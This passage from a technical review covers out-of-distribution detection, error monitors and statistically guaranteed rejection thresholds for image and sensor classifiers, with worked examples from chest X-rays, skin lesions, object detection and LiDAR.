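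Red marks might have differed from black ones in some other way, such as size. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts while keeping their texture, and most methods still did worse on colours unlike the lesion. They also trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, and added small squares to the test films. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training films and retrained the classifier, the score detected dark squares better.

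The table shows the average fall in AUROC on the skin images when marks and charts had a colour unlike the lesion.

| Type of method | Average fall in AUROC (points) |
|---|---|
| Based on internal features | 7.1 |
| Based on the classifier's output or last features | 1.5 |
| Requiring changes to the classifier or its training | 6.5 |
| Using a separate model | 6.8 |

The effect varied widely within the last two groups. A method with a small fall isn't necessarily good. On colour charts unlike the lesion, the best output-based method had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.96 for the best feature-based one.

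Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to how many feature-based methods weight deviations. The Mahalanobis score, for example, gives little weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot, and colour differences tended to fall along those directions. Varying the colours of the training images helped some methods and harmed others. The team also used colour charts to find the five most colour-sensitive directions in the features. Removing these was more reliable and also narrowed the gap for ink marks.

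This matters in medicine because a hospital can often identify a new scanner from an image's metadata, but the metadata rarely indicates a pen mark. The marks that the detectors missed also lowered the classifier's accuracy, by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. A hospital that tests a detector only with marks resembling the lesion would overestimate how well the detector works.

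### Why no detector works for every shift

These failures might only mean that nobody has found the right method yet. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that some of them are unavoidable for any method that trains only on familiar data. If a share α of new inputs is unfamiliar, the risk of a detector h is

R(h) = (1 − α) · (error on familiar inputs) + α · (error on unfamiliar inputs)

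Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given n familiar examples, produces a detector whose expected risk exceeds the lowest available risk by at most ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same algorithm and bound must work for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, because the pair isn't known in advance.

This is impossible whenever the two distributions overlap. Suppose brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 2 for familiar films and between 1 and 3 for unfamiliar ones. Half of each group lies between 1 and 2, where the two groups can't be distinguished by brightness. A detector has to either accept or flag the films in this range.

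| Share of unfamiliar films (α) | Risk if it accepts the overlap | Risk if it flags the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The right choice depends on α, but the training films are all familiar and contain no information about α. Whichever option the algorithm picks, its risk will be 40 points too high in one of the two cases, and more training films won't help.

Fang and colleagues proved four impossibility theorems, two for risk and two for AUROC. Some involve the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available detectors can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. The VC dimension is finite for most neural networks.

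| Measure | Distributions considered | Detection is not learnable if |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | All pairs | At least two available detectors flag different inputs |
| Risk | Pairs that don't overlap | The VC dimension is finite, some detector flags each input, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept |
| AUROC | All pairs | Two available scores disagree about the order of some two inputs |
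| AUROC | Pairs that don't overlap | The corresponding VC dimension d is finite, some score can rank each input as the least familiar, and there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs |

The first and third conditions hold for any useful set of detectors, so no method can work for all distributions. The other two show that removing the overlap isn't enough.

For fully connected neural networks and distributions that don't overlap, detection is still learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a 32-by-32 colour image has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, so little can be inferred from this result about realistic training sets. When the familiar data can come from only a finite number of distributions, detection (measured by risk) is learnable if and only if a "compatibility" condition holds, which requires that, for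 each familiar distribution, a single detector can come close to the lowest possible error on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers should build different detectors for different situations instead of looking for a universal one.

### What changes without a fixed sample size

The definition above requires one sample size to be enough for every pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability and also study a weaker, non-uniform version. In that version, the algorithm must still reach any target accuracy, but it may need more examples for some distributions than for others.

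Suppose every unfamiliar input is known to be more than a distance τ from every familiar one. An algorithm can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept only inputs that fall inside a ball. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the balls fill the familiar region. If τ is 0.1 and the familiar inputs lie along a line of length 1, covering the line takes at least 5 examples, while a line of length 1,000 takes at least 5,000. No single sample size is enough for every length, so detection isn't uniformly learnable, but the algorithm succeeds on any particular line given enough examples.

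| What the designer can assume | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar regions don't overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the density of either group changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
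| They don't overlap, and the familiar region is convex (has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As in the row above, and the familiar inputs have a density, so they can't pile up on the region's edge | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The first row remains negative because unfamiliar inputs could lie in any gap between the training examples, however small. A detector that accepts inputs in these gaps may accept all the unfamiliar inputs, while one that flags them raises false alarms on most new familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can guarantee a risk below α(1 − α) in this case, where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of accepting everything.

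The result for well-separated regions may help explain why detectors do well on far shifts. It is less useful for near shifts, because the designer has to know the distance τ in advance and the regions have to be that far apart in the space the detector uses. Dogs and cats look different to people, but the features of the three-category network above barely separated them.

### Using unlabelled new inputs

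The algorithms in these theorems learn only from familiar data. A hospital can do better if it collects a batch of new films before deciding which ones to hand over, even if nobody has diagnosed them yet. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first guarantees for this setting that hold however the new inputs differ from the old. The approach is known as PQ learning, after the old distribution P and the new one Q. The algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, and produces a classifier and a rule for abstaining. With high probability, they satisfy

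Pr(the system accepts a new input and gets it wrong) ≤ ε

Pr(the system rejects an input from the old distribution) ≤ ε

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that a system needs both the option to abstain and access to the unlabelled new inputs if those inputs can be arbitrary. Suppose a film is abnormal when its brightness falls in some unknown narrow range, and no training film fell there. Without access to the new films, the system would have to reject any film that falls in a gap between the training films, including many ordinary cases. With access, it can look for ranges where new films are unusually common. If a range contains 40% of the new films but only 0.2% of the old ones, rejecting it removes the danger while rejecting few films from familiar patients.

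The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, not of the accepted ones. If ε is 1% and the system accepts only 2% of the new films, half of its accepted answers could be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the same rule gives the correct label for old and new inputs, and that this rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity. A new disease that none of the labels describes would break the first assumption.

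*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that abstention under PQ learning increases only in proportion to the shift. If d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs, the system rejects at most a fraction ε + d of new inputs. For example, if ε is 1% and a tenth of the films come from a new machine whose images look nothing like the old ones, the system rejects at most 11% of the films. If all the films come from that machine, d is 1 and the system may reject everything.

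*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) studies a cruder approach, in which the algorithm either accepts or rejects the whole batch. If it accepts, its error rate on the new inputs must be at most ε, and it must accept if nothing has changed. But it can reject an entire batch because of a tiny shift. If 1% of a month's films came from a new machine, the radiologists might have to read all of that month's films.

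Both approaches can also take too much computation. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm has to find the rule that best fits a set of labelled examples, which is intractable even for some very simple kinds of rule. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a 2021 result by Kalai and Kanade, which implies that PQ learning of conjunctions (rules such as "abnormal if A and B are both present") is at least as hard as a learning problem that has been unsolved for decades.

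Klivans and colleagues proved that accepting or rejecting whole batches is as hard as rejecting individual inputs when nothing is known about the training distribution. When the batch method rejects, it has found a difference between old and new inputs. Their algorithm combines many such differences to divide the inputs into regions, then rejects the regions that contain many new inputs and hardly any old ones. Faster algorithms exist for two cases, but neither covers a neural network that reads chest X-rays. In the first, the rule being learned is simple and the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal one. In the second, the rule draws a single flat boundary and the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the new ones.

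## Whether an unfamiliar input is one the model gets wrong

Even a detector that flagged every unfamiliar film would miss some of the X-ray classifier's errors, because the classifier also makes mistakes on familiar films. There are four possible cases, since a film can be familiar or unfamiliar and the classifier can get it right or wrong.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
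| Familiar input | An ordinary chest film that the model correctly reports as normal | An ordinary chest film with a small tumour that the model misses |
| Unfamiliar input | A low-contrast film from a new machine that the model reads correctly | A knee film that the model labels as lung disease |

A fallback trigger should catch both cases in the right-hand column. A perfect novelty detector instead catches both cases in the bottom row, so it hands over the knee and the low-contrast film but not the missed tumour. Researchers disagree about whether handing over the low-contrast film is a mistake.

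### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues think a monitor makes a mistake when it rejects an unfamiliar input that the model gets right, because the user, such as a hospital, loses a correct answer. In their view, researchers adopted OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection, assuming that a model is correct on inputs like its training data. A stand-in is useful when the real goal is hard to measure, but error detection is easy to measure here because test images have labels, so anyone can count how many of the model's errors a monitor rejects.

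To test how well unfamiliarity stands in for error, they simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and nothing else. They could do this because they knew which images were unfamiliar. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets: three of new objects, three of altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three of images changed to fool the network. With two networks, this made 54 tests.

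On new objects, this perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median test. It caught a smaller share on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The share of errors caught depends heavily on how many unfamiliar inputs a test contains. Suppose a classifier gets 3% of familiar films wrong and 60% of unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar films | Unfamiliar films | Errors on familiar films | Errors on unfamiliar films | Errors a perfect novelty detector catches |
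|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 150 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 297 | 60 | 17% |

A benchmark in which half the images are unfamiliar can make a novelty detector look much safer than it would be in a hospital.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the two ways of scoring them gave different rankings. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that accepts an input only if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the most errors but did not have the same lead in catching unfamiliar images.

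Designers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including the few that the model gets wrong. Focusing on errors suggested leaving those out, which raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%. The share of its rejections that were errors stayed at 68%.

### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs anyway

A model always gets an unfamiliar input wrong if the correct label isn't one it can output. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears. It may correctly label an ape of a breed it wasn't trained on, but it can't be right about a meerkat. Guérin and colleagues agree about inputs like the meerkat, so the disagreement is only about inputs like the unfamiliar ape.

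A correct answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) describes OOD detection as a way to abstain where "it is unreasonable to expect the classifier to generalise". Guérin's group needed the correct labels to find that a network still classified more than 80% of brightened photographs correctly. The hospital knows its classifier's error rate on familiar films because someone tested it, but without diagnosed films from its new machine, it can't tell whether the classifier gets 80% or 40% of those right.

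This is a good reason to hand over films from the new machine until radiologists have checked a sample. If the classifier does well on that sample, continuing to hand over every such film wastes their time. The argument also doesn't apply to tumours the classifier misses on ordinary films, so it doesn't justify using novelty detection alone as a measure of safety.

For some models, it is hard even to tell which inputs are unfamiliar. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *OODBench* that vision-language models have no fixed list of labels and that developers often keep the training data private. They also report that OOD research has been moving from detecting new categories towards detecting failures.

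### Confidence and novelty scores on the same task

Until about 2022, researchers studying wrong answers, unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty mostly used separate tests. Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from all these fields on one benchmark, FD-Shifts, by measuring how well each score separated a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. The benchmark included tissue slides and camera-trap photographs of animals as well as the usual small images.

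No published method beat softmax confidence across the full range of failures. Novelty scores did better only on images of new objects. The table shows the AURC (average selective risk, where lower is better) for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Unseen members of known categories | 0.070 | 0.158 |
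| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New objects, from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New objects, from Tiny ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

For the last three rows, Jaeger and colleagues left out familiar images that the classifier got wrong. Those rows therefore compare new objects only with familiar images it got right, and don't show how well a score detects both kinds of failure at once.

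They also found that rounding can make softmax confidence less reliable. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounded many very high confidences to exactly 1, so those images could not be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the vision transformer's AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.859 to 0.949.

Results on medical images were similar. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that a score can be good at OOD detection or well calibrated and still be poor at detecting wrong answers.

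Later work has mostly confirmed these results. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores computed from the label probabilities were still the best at detecting wrong answers in both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests a different kind of score, based on whether the label and confidence stay the same after each of six small changes to an image, such as a slight rotation or blur. Over 201 evaluations, this score was on average worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors on clean images in every family of models. For one family, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it needed 8 to 15 times the computation.

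Their explanation is that the original logits already contain most of the information. If the top two logits are 4 and 1, a change to the image can flip the label only if it moves the logits a distance of at least 3/√2 ≈ 2.1. Labels that flip easily therefore mostly have a small gap between the top two logits, which softmax confidence already reflects. Among images with similar gaps, the distance moved barely predicted errors (AUROC 0.515). The extra test did help on photographs with added noise, where confidence was misleading.

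### Rejecting likely errors and unfamiliar inputs together

A hospital's chest X-ray model will receive knee films and ambiguous chest films through the same queue. Researchers call the task of rejecting both "selective classification with out-of-distribution data", or SCOD. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) groups unfamiliar inputs with the familiar ones that the model gets wrong, and tries to separate both from the inputs it gets right.

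Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extended Chow's rule to this problem. Suppose a share π of films is unfamiliar. For a film x, let r(x) be the model's chance of error if the film is familiar, and let g(x) be how many times more probable the film is among unfamiliar films than among familiar ones. In the simplest case, a wrong answer costs 1, any answer on an unfamiliar film also costs 1, and a referral costs ε. If p(x) is the density of familiar films, then up to a common factor

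cost of answering = (1 − π) p(x) r(x) + π p(x) g(x)

cost of referring = ε [(1 − π) p(x) + π p(x) g(x)]

Dividing both by (1 − π) p(x) and rearranging gives the rule, which is to refer the film when

r(x) + (1 − ε) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > ε

If there are no unfamiliar films, π is 0 and the rule is the same as Chow's. Changing the costs changes only the weight on g(x). For ε = 0.05 and π = 1%, the weight is about 0.0096.

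| Film | r(x) | g(x) | Combined score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chest | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.011 | Answer |
| Chest with an ambiguous shadow | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.301 | Refer |
| Knee | 0.01 | 1,000 | 9.6 | Refer |
| Slightly unusual chest | 0.03 | 3 | 0.059 | Refer |

The knee and the ordinary chest both have an r(x) of 0.01, so no threshold on r(x) alone can separate them. A threshold on g(x) alone can't separate the ambiguous shadow from the ordinary chest either, because g(x) is 0.1 for both. The last film is slightly doubtful on both measures, and only the sum exceeds the limit.

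Franc and colleagues illustrated the difference with artificial data for which they knew the exact values of r and g. The classifier was about 91% confident on the unfamiliar inputs. The system had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones.

| Score | AUROC for novelty | Error rate on accepted familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| g only (ideal novelty detector) | 0.88 | 15.7% |
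| r only (ideal error detector) | 0.76 | Could not meet the limits |
| r + 0.2g | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| r and g with the best weight | 0.88 | 13.3% |

The ideal novelty detector had the joint highest AUROC and the highest error rate of the scores that met the limits.

Narasimhan and colleagues derived the same kind of rule and proved that softmax confidence can fail even when the classifier is perfect for its own labels. Suppose one film has a 95% chance of being normal and a 5% chance of being abnormal. Another has a 9.5% chance of being normal, a 0.5% chance of being abnormal and a 90% chance of showing a new disease. A classifier trained only on the first two labels gives both films 95% confidence because the ratio between those labels is the same.

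### Estimating the second score

The rule depends on g(x), which the hospital can't calculate without knowing what the unfamiliar films will be like. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that no method can learn the best joint rule from familiar data alone for every possible distribution. This extends the impossibility results for OOD detection to the joint problem.

Their own method, POSCOD, also uses a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment. It trains a second classifier to tell these from the training inputs and converts that classifier's output into an estimate of g. The table shows ImageNet results for a risk that gives equal weight to errors on accepted familiar images and to the share of unfamiliar images accepted. The figures are averages over the possible thresholds, and lower is better.

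| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 17.5% | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Best combination with an existing novelty score | 17.0% | 13.0% | 6.8% |
| Combination with POSCOD's estimate of g | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.2% |

On the two near sets, adding an existing novelty score barely helped. The large gains came from POSCOD's unlabelled batch, half of which was unfamiliar images from the same collection as the test images. A hospital that has never received a film of a new disease cannot assemble such a batch for it.

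*Know When to Abstain* (2025) scores both error and novelty with one ratio, which compares how probable an input is among those the model gets right and among those it gets wrong. The ratio covers every kind of shift, but the designer still has to estimate what the inputs the model gets wrong look like, including ones it has not yet received.

Even a simple combination of novelty detection and confidence checks can help when the novelty detector suits the shift. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested such a system on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The classifier's accuracy was 80.5% on familiar recordings and 67.5% when the test included recordings distorted by resampling. Rejecting low-confidence recordings improved accuracy on the familiar ones, but only the novelty detector was effective against the distorted ones. Using both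 gave the highest accuracy. Such joint tests are still uncommon, according to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), because most measures assess the detection of unfamiliar inputs and the detection of misclassified inputs separately.

### Training a monitor on the model's failures

To catch errors, a designer can collect examples of them and train a monitor to predict new ones. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* for YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in images. They labelled an image "unsafe" if YOLOv8 missed at least one person in it, and "safe" otherwise.

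Their monitor, KGFP, compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It works in four steps:

1. Both networks process the image.
2. Two trained encoders turn their features into lists of 64 numbers.
3. The monitor computes the cosine similarity between the lists. Training pushes this towards 1 for safe images and towards −1 for unsafe ones.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, the monitor rejects the image.

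They set the threshold at a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of safe images. The table shows person recall, the share of people in the accepted images whom YOLOv8 found. The shifted images include cartoons, sketches, paintings and bad weather.

| Test images | No monitor | ViM | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| Bad weather | 66.1% | 67.3% | 71.4% |
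| Sketches | 24.9% | 34.1% | 29.5% |
| Average over six kinds of shift | 29.1% | 32.4% | 34.2% |

On ordinary photographs, the novelty detector ViM hardly helped, because YOLOv8 misses people even in familiar scenes. KGFP had the advantage of training on labelled failures. However, a simpler monitor that used the same labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1%, so the labels alone don't explain KGFP's improvement.

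YOLOv8 still misses 15.5% of the people in the ordinary photographs that KGFP accepts, and the system gives no warning about these misses. Some of the improvement probably comes from rejecting crowded scenes, where YOLOv8 has more chances to miss someone. The 5% rate counts only safe images, so it doesn't show how many images the backup would receive in total.

Under shift, YOLOv8 misses an average of 65.8% of the people in accepted images. Zimmermann and colleagues' own results contradict their conclusion that recall is about 85% on novel images too. The monitor, which learned from failures on ordinary photographs, did worse on sketches than ViM, which had no examples of failure.

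## Thresholds with statistical guarantees

Designers choose a trigger's threshold using a limited number of past cases, so its measured error rate depends partly on chance. If a threshold's true error rate is 2%, a sample of 100 accepted films has a 13% chance of containing no errors. A hospital that tries many thresholds will probably find one that looks better than it is. Several statistical methods account for chance, all using calibration cases, which have known labels and were not used to train the model.

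### A bound on selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure that finds a threshold for a chosen error rate on accepted cases. It relies on an exact bound for a single threshold. If the model gets k of n accepted calibration cases wrong, the bound b is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

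Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

For example, 5 errors in 1,000 accepted films is an observed rate of 0.5%. With δ = 5%, the bound is about 1.05%.

The procedure then searches for the threshold:

1. Sort the m calibration cases by confidence and put the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the accepted cases and compute the bound.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
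4. Repeat about log₂ m times, halving the remaining range each time, and return the last threshold with its bound.

With 5,000 cases this takes 13 steps. Each step uses δ/13 in place of δ, so the chance that any of the 13 bounds is wrong stays below δ. The hospital should check the final bound, because sometimes no threshold reaches the target.

The guarantee holds however bad the confidence score is, though a bad score leaves little coverage. The table shows results with δ = 0.1%.

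| Test images | Target error rate | Error rate on accepted images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 4.74% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet, correct label among the top five | 2% | 1.89% | 59.4% |

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration films and wants the set to contain the correct label 90% of the time. The common "split" version works as follows:

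1. Score each calibration film by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its correct label.
2. Sort the n scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted miss rate. Here that is the 90th of 99. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new film, include every label with a score of 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

A film that the model scores 96% for "normal" gets the prediction set {normal}. If the model scores the two labels 55% and 45%, the set contains both, and the hospital can send the film to the radiologist.

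The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the calibration films and the new film were equally likely to come in any order. The new film's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, add that if no scores tie, the prediction set's coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration films.

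With set coverage of 90%, the error rate on accepted films can still exceed 10%. Suppose half of 1,000 films get both labels. Those sets always contain the correct label, so all 100 permitted misses could fall on the 500 films with a single label. Then 20% of the answers the hospital uses would be wrong.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea to other kinds of loss. For a trigger, the loss can be 1 when the system accepts a film and gets it wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let λ be the confidence threshold, R̂(λ) the average loss on n calibration films and B the largest possible loss. The method picks the smallest λ for which

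[n · R̂(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ α

This is the average loss after adding one extra film on which the system does as badly as possible. With 999 calibration films and a 1% limit, the system may accept at most 9 wrong answers, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%.

We can see why this works by supposing that the new film's loss is also known and choosing the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 films is at most α. By exchangeability, the new film is equally likely to be any of these, so its expected loss is at most α. The real method uses the largest possible loss for the new film, so its threshold is at least as high. Raising the threshold can't add accepted errors, so the limit still holds.

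The result limits the generalised risk, which is the share of all films whose answers are accepted but wrong. If the trigger accepts a third of the films, a 1% limit allows up to 3% of the accepted answers to be wrong.

Selective risk is harder to control directly because it can rise when the threshold does, as it did in Doku's inversion zones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can then fail by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) explains the failure with an example in which nearly every threshold is unsafe but each has some chance of looking safe on the calibration data. If that chance is 1% and the thresholds are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 unsafe thresholds will look safe.

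They also prove a limit on how far the average loss can exceed the target when the designer chooses from a fixed list of thresholds and the last one is safe. For losses between 0 and 1 and a list of 100 thresholds, the excess is at most 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases and 0.56 points with 100,000. These limits are of little help to a hospital with a 1% target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead proves that the guarantee holds whenever the choice of threshold is sufficiently stable.

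### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by testing, for each threshold, the hypothesis that it is unsafe, meaning that its risk is above α. The p-value is an upper limit on the probability of seeing results at least this good if the hypothesis were true. For selective risk, it is the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer among the accepted films if the true error rate were exactly α.

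Suppose the limit is 1%, δ is 5% and the hospital tests three thresholds from the strictest down.

| Threshold | Accepted films | Errors | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 1.8% | Safe |
| 0.98 | 600 | 1 | 1.7% | Safe |
| 0.97 | 700 | 3 | 8.1% | Stop |

The hospital can use a threshold of 0.98. At 0.97, the observed error rate is 0.43%, but three errors in 700 films is not strong enough evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

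Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the total chance of approving an unsafe threshold at 5%. The hospital must choose the order before it looks at the calibration results. It could instead divide the 5% equally among the three tests, which allows any order, but none of the three p-values would then be low enough.

| Method | What stays within the limit | Kind of guarantee | Main assumptions |
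|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound | Selective risk | With probability at least 1 − δ | Independent cases from one distribution |
| Split conformal prediction | Chance that the set misses the correct label | On average | Exchangeability |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss | On average | Exchangeability, and a bounded loss that never rises with λ |
| Learn then Test | Any risk with a valid p-value, including selective risk | With probability at least 1 − δ | Independent cases from one distribution |

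"On average" includes averaging over all the calibration samples that the hospital might have drawn, so the miss rate resulting from any one sample can exceed the limit. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, report that with 500 calibration cases and a 10% limit, the resulting miss rate has a 48% chance of being above 10%. A guarantee "with probability at least 1 − δ" limits this chance to δ.

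### Limiting false alarms but not misses

The same reasoning about ranks can set the threshold of a novelty detector. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compute

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration films that look at least as unfamiliar as x) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 999 familiar films look at least as unfamiliar as a new one, the new film's p-value is 10/1,000, or 1%. A new film of a familiar kind has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 5% or less, so flagging every film with a p-value in that range causes false alarms on at most 5% of familiar films, on average.

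This guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar films, because the calibration data contain none. A detector that gave every film a random score would still raise false alarms on only 5% of familiar films, but it would miss 95% of unfamiliar ones. The density model that assigned higher probability to house numbers than to its own training images would miss even more of the house numbers, because most of their p-values would be close to 1.

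Learn then Test describes a system that had to meet two limits on CIFAR-10. It could flag at most 5% of familiar images as unfamiliar, and its label sets for the rest could miss the correct answer at most 1% of the time. The system also flagged over 99% of a set of ImageNet images, but this rate was measured rather than guaranteed and could be much lower on other unfamiliar images.

A strict limit on false alarms also requires many familiar films for calibration. With n calibration films, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.1% can't flag anything unless n is at least 999.

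### The minimum number of cases

A simple calculation gives the least evidence that can support an error limit. Suppose a model makes no errors on n accepted films. If its true error rate were α, this would happen with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. To show that the rate is below α, this probability has to be at most δ, so

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is 298.1, so the hospital needs 299 films.

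| Error limit | Films needed at 95% confidence | Films needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Making the limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many films, while raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra films. A single error raises the number needed from 299 to 473. Only accepted films count towards selective risk, so a trigger with 20% coverage needs about 1,500 diagnosed films to provide 299 accepted ones. The films must also be independent, so ten films of the same patient can't be counted as ten cases.

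### Groups and individual patients

A method can be accurate on average and still always fail for one group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a medical prediction that is right for 95% of patients but for none under 25. If 4% of patients are under 25, 99% accuracy among the rest is enough to reach 95% overall.

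A hospital can protect a group it names in advance by using that group's films to set a separate threshold. Each group then needs its own 299 accepted films for a 1% limit, and finding that many can be hard for rare conditions.

Barber and colleagues describe earlier proofs that no method can give a guarantee for every individual patient without assumptions about the data. When a measurement is continuous, such as an exact blood pressure, the calibration data almost certainly contain no patient with the same value as a new patient. Other patients are informative only if similar patients have similar outcomes, which is an assumption. A method that must work without that assumption has to give intervals of infinite average length at almost every such value. The equivalent for a trigger would be to hand over nearly every case.

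Barber and colleagues also studied the weaker goal of protecting every group that makes up at least a share g of patients, whether or not anyone has named it. The simple way is to lower the overall miss rate from α to α · g. For 95% set coverage in every group of at least 10% of patients, overall coverage must then be 99.5%, which usually means much wider intervals. They proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions. Guarantees for a limited family of groups, such as patients similar to a given one, are more practical.

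### A LiDAR threshold in new conditions

All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tests what happens when they don't. The system it studies finds cars in data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Four networks each draw boxes around possible cars, and the system keeps a detection if at least three networks agree on it. The system uses two uncertainty scores. One measures how much the networks' boxes differ, and the other rises as the networks become less confident that a car is there. The system rejects detections whose score is above a threshold.

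Patel and Jung set limits on the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones in each frame (one scan of the scene), averaged over frames. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with two looser exploratory limits of 5% and 10%. They used Learn then Test to choose thresholds in one condition, then applied them unchanged in another. The conditions differed in distance (near or far cars), weather (clear or rain) or driving dataset (KITTI or nuScenes, each with its own trained detector). For each change, they used a confidence interval to classify the share of wrong detections as within the limit, above it or undecided.

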